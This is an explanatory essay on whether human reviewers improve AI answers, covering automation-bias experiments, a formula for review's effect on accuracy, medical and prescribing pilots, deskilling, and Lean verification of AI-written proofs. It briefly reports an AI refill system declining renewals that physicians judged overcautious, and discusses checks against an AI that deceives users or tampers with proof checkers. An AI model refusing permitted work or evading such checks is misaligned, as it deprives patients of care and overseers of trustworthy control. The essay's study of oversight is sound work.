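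In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right switched to a wrong answer that agreed with the AI. In 29 others, the AI led an expert from a wrong answer to a right one. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' estimates moved closer to the true percentages on average, so the AI helped overall, even though it sometimes pushed an estimate to the wrong side of the threshold.

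The 7 per cent figure is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates how often experts gave way when they were right and the AI was wrong. But estimates of this kind vary a good deal, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency.

Psychologists often measure the influence of advice by how far a person moves towards it. An expert who first says 20 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has moved halfway, which gives a weight of 0.5. The average in this experiment was 0.51, on a version of the measure that runs from 0 to 1. Earlier research found that people typically move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice. Moving halfway is roughly right if the adviser is as accurate as the person and makes independent errors. The pathologists also moved towards the AI when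 its estimate was poor, though less far.

A ten-second countdown did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, at an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19 without time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues nonetheless thought that automation bias was not the main problem, because the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept any suggestion, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment.

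### Whether a rigged chatbot says much about a good one

Experiments with an assistant rigged to be wrong half the time reveal little about how much harm people would suffer by deferring to one that is usually right. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles alone, 71.0 per cent when the chatbot was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would have solved 69 per cent. Any chatbot that was right more than 36 per cent of the time would have raised their average score, so even the rigged one did. The participants who received pay and feedback were better at the puzzles and needed a chatbot that was right 53 per cent of the time, so they gained nothing from the rigged one.

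The objection also affects how harshly to judge the participants. Nobody had told them that the chatbot was unreliable, and people used to good answers from ChatGPT had some reason to expect good answers here too. Following its advice could have been a reasonable policy that happened to fail. In an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map".

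But the objection does not fully explain the third experiment. Participants who received feedback could discover that the chatbot kept failing, and on average they would have done better by solving the puzzles themselves than by copying it every time. They still followed more than half of its wrong answers, though they had only six puzzles with the chatbot in which to learn that it was unreliable.

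Beck and colleagues tested whether the accuracy of early suggestions changes how people treat later ones. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. Participants got no feedback, though, so those who failed to spot the early errors had no reason to become more careful.

A more reliable machine might also make people less watchful. Earlier research reviewed by Beck and colleagues found that automation bias was stronger when an algorithm had already proved superior, and that users made more errors if they saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses. People may therefore catch a smaller share of a good machine's errors, although it makes fewer. They may accept wrong advice from such a machine more than 80 per cent of the time, even though the rigged chatbot exaggerates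 how often accepting advice does harm.

Studies of systems that nobody had rigged to give wrong advice mostly found more benefit than harm. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant helped people review default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond. Wrong recommendations misled a few reviewers on each legal requirement, but correct ones helped more.

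*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. The AI systems got 30 to 80 per cent of the questions right. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI partners and then gave a final answer. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9 per cent of cases and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7 per cent. These rates are not comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80 per cent, which counts only cases where people asked for advice and it was wrong. The players were also skilled, motivated and able to discuss the suggestions with teammates. Their errors fell from 28 to 18 per cent over the rounds.

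People may be of little help on the questions a machine is most likely to get wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, and in those cases people who saw its output adopted its answer more than half the time. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 points on the questions the model got right but made no significant difference on those it got wrong. People who saw the model's wrong answers did no worse than unaided people, but they were not much better at correcting them.

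### Explanations, pay and effort

Explanations don't always help people tell good advice from bad. Peh and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Explaining an answer through similar cases or the features behind it, or showing how uncertain the AI was, generally made no difference. Twenty of the studies used people without relevant expertise, so experts might benefit more.

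*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. In the notebook puzzle, a notebook and a pen cost £1.10 together, and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen. A chatbot might say that the pen costs 10p because £1.10 minus £1 is 10p. A reader can find the mistake by adding up the prices, since a 10p pen and a £1.10 notebook would cost £1.20. If a program reports only that it gave weight to the texture in one corner of a tissue image, a pathologist has no similarly simple way to check its answer.

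Gor and colleagues found that quiz teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues in the question, which players could check. But players were also swayed by explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. When humans and AI disagreed, choosing the side with the higher confidence score worked hardly better than chance.

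Other methods make people think before they accept an answer. Raees and Papangelis found good results from offering a second opinion and from cognitive forcing, which includes making people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. But a second opinion can do harm if it supports a mistake. When one of a quiz team's two AI partners agreed with the team's wrong first answer, the team missed the correct suggestion 64.5 per cent of the time.

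The evidence on paying people for accuracy is mixed. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a 75p bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it had no meaningful effect. However, the bonus was small and hard to win, and no bonus would have taught people accounting rules they did not understand. Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and also told them immediately whether they were right. The feedback may have mattered more than the money, but the two effects cannot be separated because the same people got both.

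### Deference in ordinary conversations

In most of these experiments the question had a right answer and the participants had little at stake. People also ask AI systems about their relationships, their health and what they ought to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to study 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

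Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose a resident has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An AI assistant could wrongly convince her that the forest is degraded scrub. It could press her into ranking economic needs above conservation when that isn't really her view. Or it could draft a public comment for her that misstates her position. Deferring to the assistant counts as disempowerment only if it has one of these effects.

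Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for such harm, since they could seldom see what users valued or what they did after a conversation. Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, in which a conversation could seriously distort a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

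Some users treated Claude as an authority over them. They called it "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions and said it knew better than they did, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges. Others repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's messages word for word. There was evidence of actual harm in a few cases. Some users said they regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

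These rates measure the potential for harm, not how many people AI has harmed. The true figure may be lower, because many users may have ignored the advice. But Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, so they could have missed harm that builds up over many of them. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and may be a change in which users give ratings.

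Users gave these riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation, and developers use human approval to train their models. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Although developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user. The researchers suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to people's long-term interests, but they also allow that many people may simply want to defer.

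## What a human reviewer adds when the machine is more accurate

A hospital that uses an accurate diagnostic program will usually still ask a doctor to approve its answers. Whether she makes the final answers more accurate depends on her catch rate and her false override rate, the shares of its wrong and right answers that she changes. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bone is broken, the two combine like this:

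change in accuracy = machine error rate × catch rate − machine accuracy × false override rate

Suppose a doctor reviewing a program's answers corrects 40 per cent of its errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of its correct answers. A program that is 80 per cent accurate makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases. She corrects 80 of them and spoils 24 of the 800 correct answers, so her review raises accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. A program that is 98 per cent accurate makes only 20 errors. She corrects 8 of them and spoils about 29 of the 980 correct answers, so her review lowers accuracy by about 2.1 points.

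Her judgement is equally good in both cases, but with the better program she has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. To break even, she could spoil no more than 8 of the 980 correct answers, a false override rate of about 0.8 per cent. Even if she caught all 20 errors, she would still make the results worse, because she would spoil 29 correct answers.

| Machine accuracy | Change from review (catch rate 40%, false override rate 3%) | Break-even false override rate |
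|---|---|---|
| 80% | +5.6 points | 10% |
| 90% | +1.3 points | 4.4% |
| 95% | −0.9 points | 2.1% |
| 98% | −2.1 points | 0.8% |
| 99.5% | −2.8 points | 0.2% |

Review improves accuracy only if the catch rate divided by the false override rate exceeds the number of correct answers the machine gives for each wrong one. That number is 4 for the weaker program and 49 for the stronger one. This doctor's ratio is about 13, so her review improves any program that is less than 93 per cent accurate and reduces the accuracy of any better one.

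The two rates may change as the machine becomes more reliable, since people may watch it less closely but also override it less often. So the rates have to come from experiments with real reviewers.

### People alone, AI alone and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of today's systems existed. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect.

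The average combines a gain and a loss. The combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone where the AI was better. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are mostly about human review.

One experiment in the collection used the same set-up for several tasks, each with a program that was 73 per cent accurate. People alone were 55 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews. With the program's help they reached 69 per cent, 4 points below the program alone. At classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the program. They must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the program's errors to score 17 points higher than it did. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest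 that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

Most of the experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. In the few that asked them to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though the gain was not statistically significant. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the AI and others to people in advance.

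Later trials used language models, which can handle a whole medical case. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024 in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with conventional resources scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Physicians with the model decided what to ask it, so they may never have seen the answers that produced this score.

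Many doctors also ignore a tool that would help them. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 American physicians managed cases that general doctors had referred to specialists for advice. They did better with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, or with any resource they liked, than with conventional resources only. But some physicians who had access to AI never used it, and users outperformed non-users by an even larger margin. Part of that margin may reflect which doctors chose to use AI.

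### Where reviewers lost accuracy

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of skin disease, gives enough detail to apply the formula. In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone before seeing the answer of an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. After rating whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could keep or change their own.

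The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent, so the physicians' final answers were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than CORA's.

| | CORA right (644 cases) | CORA wrong (92 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 cases, 467 right at the end | 48 cases, 31 right at the end |
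| Physician wrong at first | 171 cases, 110 right at the end | 44 cases, none right at the end |

The physicians caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors, a catch rate of 34 per cent. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right, a false override rate of 10 per cent. In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it. In 17 cases, physicians gave up a right answer after seeing wrong advice. By this count, they lost more accuracy by sticking to their own mistakes than through the false reliance named in the study's title. The pathologists in the previous section were similarly reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment.

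The cited passages affected both kinds of mistake. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, she kept her answer in 23 of 25 cases if she thought no passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought one did. Physicians should not simply have trusted themselves whenever the citations were poor, though, because CORA was right more often even without apparent support. Among those cases, CORA alone was right in 50 and the physician alone in 25. Physicians who kept their answers in these cases kept 23 right answers and 33 wrong ones.

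A reviewer who always chose the right answer when either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right would have been correct in 692 cases, or 94 per cent, which is 6.5 points better than CORA alone. Physicians would have had to keep their own answer in the 48 cases where only they were right and switch to CORA's in the 171 where only CORA was right. These were exam-style questions, however, and Chanda and colleagues included only those for which CORA had judged its sources sufficient. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement over the physicians' first answers may have come from the second look.

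In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), doctors edited an AI's work instead of choosing between two answers. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. An AI system built by Google, where most of the researchers worked, interviewed each patient by text and drafted notes with a diagnosis and a plan. A group of junior doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same task with the same scenarios. An experienced doctor then edited the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent doctors judged the diagnoses before and after the edits.

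The reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the AI's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. They improved 12 of the junior doctors' 60 diagnoses and 10 of those by the nurses and assistants. This fits the formula, since the weaker drafts left the reviewers more to correct. The researchers warn that the set-up probably underestimates clinicians, who do not normally work this way. Review took about 40 per cent less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

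Better scores on written cases do not necessarily mean healthier patients. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study in Kenya, physicians who rated clinicians' records found 12.7 per cent fewer treatment errors when the clinicians had an AI assistant. But pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so what counts as an error in such studies depends partly on who rates the records.

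A randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tracked outcomes for 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0 per cent of the rest, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The AI appeared safe, and any benefit was probably modest. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether clinicians with AI help did better or worse than the AI would have done by itself.

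The evidence is better for combinations of people and AI that do not give one person the last word. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, groups of people and AI systems together were more accurate than groups of either alone. People and AI made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. Pooling uses a doctor's independent opinion without relying on her to decide when it should override the AI's. But a hospital would need several opinions on each case, and its doctors would have to form theirs before seeing the AI's.

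### What accuracy leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but they seldom are. In the 98 per cent example, review corrects 8 errors in every 1,000 cases and causes about 29. It is still worthwhile if each error it corrects would have done more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each one it causes. If the program occasionally recommends a dangerous drug, and the doctor's usual mistake is to send a patient for an unnecessary appointment, the difference in harm easily exceeds that ratio.

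An organisation can limit the harm from a reviewer's mistakes by letting her veto the machine's answer but not substitute her own. She can then stop a prescription and refer the patient elsewhere, but she can't replace the right cream with the wrong one. This only works where delay does little harm, because vetoing emergency treatment could be as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis.

The veto also protects against failures that do not show up in an accuracy figure. A doctor who notices the same odd prescription five times in a morning can have the program switched off before the fault reaches thousands of patients. In terms of the betrayal test described earlier, she reduces the loss if the machine turns out to be working against its users. She can do this without being a better diagnostician than the program, but she has to be paying attention, and someone has to act on her warning.

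Reviewers may also have information that the machine lacks. Doctors usually avoid retinoid creams in pregnancy, but a program that prescribes acne treatment from a photograph and a questionnaire could recommend one to a patient who is trying to conceive if the questionnaire doesn't cover this. As the earlier X-ray example showed, a doctor who knows something decisive can make the combined judgement more accurate than either hers or the program's alone. This advantage shrinks as machines get better at asking questions. In Google's simulated consultations, the AI asked about 64 per cent of the warning symptoms that examiners thought important, compared with 40 and 52 per cent for the two groups of clinicians.

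It may be harder to ask what the patient wants. Benzoyl peroxide, a common acne treatment, bleaches fabric, and a patient who wears a dark uniform to work may prefer something that works more slowly. Until somebody finds this out, there is no single correct prescription to score the program against. A reviewer who knows the patient can notice that a medically sound prescription is wrong for her, but one who sees only the photograph and form that the program saw has no such advantage. Some reviewers are there mainly to take the blame if something goes wrong.

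### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a year-long trial of an AI system that prescribes acne treatment to adults without an office visit. The system, from Nolla Health, uses photographs of the face and structured medical information, and can choose only from treatment pathways approved in advance. It can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

Physician review loosens in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a sample each week.

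In the first stage, the reviewer can stop a bad prescription or spoil a good one. In the second, a patient may have started treatment before she sees the case, so she may only be able to limit the harm. In the third, she never sees most cases and mainly protects future patients by spotting recurring faults. This progression is reasonable if the system is so accurate that having her approve every case does more harm than good, and if mistakes are mild and easy to reverse, as they mostly are with acne creams.

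It is less clear whether the early stages can establish how accurate the system is. If physicians review 100 prescriptions and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), assuming they notice every one. If they notice only 40 per cent of them, the true rate could be about 7 per cent. Finding no serious errors in 500 prescriptions would lower these upper limits to 0.6 and 1.5 per cent.

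Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is a poor substitute for either of the two rates in the formula, because review can raise or lower accuracy at the same level of agreement. If clinicians reject exactly 4 per cent of recommendations, review adds 4 points of accuracy when every rejection is right and removes 4 when every rejection is wrong.

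An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, has the same difficulty. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months the company's physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals that the AI recommended. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97 per cent of all recommended renewals. The second physician therefore sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disagreements. But because the second physician saw only disagreements, this step could raise the AI's approval rate but never lower it, and it could not catch renewals that the first physician had wrongly approved.

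The AI declined to renew in 28 per cent of cases, and physicians thought it overcautious in 31 per cent of those. According to slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible benchmark when physicians differ, but agreement doesn't show who was right. Reviewers who have seen the AI's answer may also lean towards it because of automation bias. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

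Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. It had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. About three months into the pilot, a status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence yet of benefits. Physicians were still authorising every renewal at that point. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers the acne pilot, requires the company to follow its safety plan and states that the arrangement is not a state endorsement.

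Both pilots would be more informative if the physicians sometimes received deliberately wrong recommendations, which would never reach a patient. The share they rejected would be a direct estimate of how often they catch errors, and repeating the test would show whether that share fell as they got used to approving.

### How disuse lowers the catch rate

There are old reasons to expect a human reviewer's contribution to fall. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers could not automate. These are mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching, and Bainbridge cited evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little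 happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs them when something has already gone wrong.

Bainbridge also saw that the problem is worse when the machine makes better decisions than people. If engineers use a computer because people can't make a decision well enough, a person who must decide whether to accept its answer has "an impossible task". A system's early years can make human monitoring look more reliable than it will be later. The first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and the plant was "riding on their skills". Their successors would have had no chance to learn those skills.

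As a reviewer's skill fades, the first change in the formula is a lower catch rate. With the 80 per cent program, a fall from 40 to 20 per cent cuts the benefit of review from 5.6 points to 1.6, and review does more harm than good once the catch rate is below 12 per cent. The false override rate may also rise, because some correct answers will seem strange to a reviewer who has forgotten the subject. Or she may give up and approve everything, in which case both rates are zero and review does nothing for accuracy, though the organisation still pays her salary and everyone else is still reassured.

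The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious areas on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software. In examinations without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648).

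A six-point fall among experienced doctors within months is worrying, but the software may not have caused all of it. Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, and the centres were doing more colonoscopies by the end. When doctors used the software, they found adenomas in about 25 per cent of patients, also below the earlier figure. That would be odd if doctors had only become worse at working unaided, whereas different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of both falls. The study measured how well doctors found adenomas without the software, which is not the same as how often they noticed its mistakes.

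A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose starting and stopping people's access to an algorithm at different, randomly chosen times. Comparing people who have just lost access with people who never had it would show how using the algorithm affected their own skill. Comparing long-standing users with first-time users would show how habit changes the way people use it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. Most reported catch rates may therefore come from reviewers still new to the machine.

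Using AI can make people worse at working without it, at least briefly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI helped people while they had it. When they lost access after about ten minutes, they performed worse and gave up more often than people who had worked alone throughout. People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so they had probably become less willing to make an effort. This matters for review because a reviewer who gives up early on a difficult case will usually let the machine's answer stand.

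In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that none of them knew, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a quiz afterwards, they scored 50 per cent, against 67 per cent for those who had worked by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. But participants who asked the assistant to explain things generally did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code for them.

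### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go have played better since 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years.

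Some of the improvement may come from professionals memorising a program's usual openings and scoring well for repeating them. Even so, the finding is evidence against the idea that people inevitably decline once a machine surpasses them.

The main difference from colonoscopy is probably how people use the machine. A Go professional studies with a program that shows her within seconds that a move was weak and what would have been better, but she plays her matches without it. A doctor whose software marks adenomas as she works gets help with the skill she would otherwise be practising, and she seldom learns what she and the software both missed. The programmers who asked for explanations used their assistant more as Go players do. Go professionals also have strong reasons to keep improving, since their income and reputation depend on how they play unaided, while a hospital reviewer's may depend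 on how many cases she gets through.

### When losing a skill matters

Few adults can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. Calculators are cheap, widely available and rarely wrong, and anyone who doubts an answer can multiply it by itself. Nobody relies on a person to catch a calculator's errors. A reviewer's loss of skill makes little difference to the results when the machine's work is this easy to check by other means, or when the machine is so accurate that she would introduce more errors than she corrected.

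Losing a skill matters more if people still have to work without the machine. Suppose the software caused the whole six-point fall in detection in the colonoscopy study. If it were unavailable for 5 per cent of examinations, it would have to raise detection by just 0.3 points in the others to make up for the loss. In the Polish centres, doctors did about 47 per cent of examinations without the software after it was introduced, so it would have had to add more than 5 points in the rest. A hospital that uses AI for half its patients may do worse than one that uses it for all of them or none.

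Average performance is the wrong test when the machine could fail for everyone at once. If every hospital in a region depends on one system, an outage leaves them all without it on the same day, and calling in outside doctors won't help if they are out of practice too. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems, which people rarely have to take over, might need the greatest investment in operator training. That expense could reduce the savings on staff that a manager bought the system to achieve.

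An experienced doctor who has let a skill lapse may recover it quickly with some practice, and she at least knows what she used to be able to do. A trainee who never learned the skill because she always had the software may not realise that anything is missing. Once the last people who learned without the software have retired, nobody is left to teach the skill or to notice that standards have slipped.

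Keeping a skill is not enough to make review useful. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, simulated people working with an AI and found that the pair never beat the better of the two alone, even when the people's skills did not fade. The result changed only when the researchers added a way for people's own ability to improve the joint answer. The simulation is simple and its outcome depends on its assumptions, but the formula also implies that a doctor's skill raises accuracy only if it lets her tell the machine's errors from its correct answers.

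Di Santi and Florida recommend testing people periodically with the AI switched off. If the software adds 4 points to doctors' detection rate, switching it off for one in ten real patients lowers the average by 0.4 points, and the whole loss falls on those patients. Doctors could instead practise unaided on recorded examinations whose findings are already known, then review a second set in which the software had missed some adenomas and marked some harmless folds. The hospital would learn both how well they detect adenomas unaided and how often they catch the software's errors.

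## How people can check work they could not have done

Practice can keep a reviewer's skills from fading, but it can't give her skills that nobody has. She may still be able to check a machine's work that requires such skills, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with the solved sudoku grid described earlier.

An extreme case came in mathematics in the autumn of 2026, when people became confident of proofs they could barely read. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems so hard that people settle for approximate answers, such as dividing a crowd into two teams so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are separated. A known method always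 separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division would. The conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee noticeably more, unless a huge class of problems that look intractable turns out to be easy.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that people seemed to understand almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told him that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She had to ask a model to piece together two basic claims about the central construction from passages all over the paper. But the proof also came in a form that a computer could check.

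### What Lean checks

That form was a file in Lean, a language that Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct. The user gives Lean a precise statement of the theorem and an argument with every step spelled out. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, and accepts or rejects the whole proof. According to Lean's reference manual, two blue ticks beside a theorem mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of that statement. A user can leave a gap by typing the word "sorry", but Lean flags it. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, so a reader can see whether the user has assumed the result.

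Spelling out every step of a proof in Lean is laborious. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a proof that relies on a computer being able to compare strings of bits and combine the results quickly. This is so obvious that he left it out when he wrote the proof for people, but it is very complicated to prove in Lean. AI systems can now write extremely long Lean proofs. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's models produced the proof, which ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading one line per second without sleeping, a person would need about 200 days to finish it.

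Lean's users confirmed the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also ran several proof checkers written by different people in different programming languages. A bug in one checker is unlikely to recur in one that somebody else wrote. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged one independent checker that accepted the full proof in under half an hour.

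The kernel's result does not depend on who wrote the proof or why. In the earlier roofing example, the homeowner could trust very little of what the company's program told her because she couldn't check its figures. But even a system trying to deceive its users could not get a false theorem past Lean, provided that the checking software was sound and the system couldn't tamper with it. The Lean manual gives a stricter procedure for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". A tool builds the submitted code in an isolated environment, rechecks the proof outside it, and confirms that the theorem matches a copy the user wrote beforehand.

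### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean checks the proof of a theorem, but not whether the theorem is the one people meant. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives a simple example. If two numbers are not negative, the square root of their product is never more than their average. For 4 and 9, the square root of 36 is 6 and the average is 6.5. Suppose an AI system writes this theorem in Lean but requires both numbers to be at least 1. Lean will accept a proof of it, and the theorem will have the same name, but it will not cover numbers such as a half and a quarter.

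Such slips occur in real projects. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten parts of a collaborative project to find faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. The project's website listed five as proved, but only three were proved in full, and the other two covered only special cases. In a separate session, a DeepSeek model produced 21 small theorems that Lean accepted, but none made progress towards the intended result.

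To know what a Lean proof establishes, a person needs to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. A strange intermediate result does no harm if Lean's kernel accepts the complete proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, this reduced what people had to check from 17 million lines to a statement that experts had already examined because it was in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had exactly the same statement as the one in Mathlib.

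Readers have more to check when a theorem's statement depends on several specialised definitions, as with VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on 23 November. The theorem compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the table has *a* and *b* in its first row and *c* and *d* in its second, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion terms. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications.

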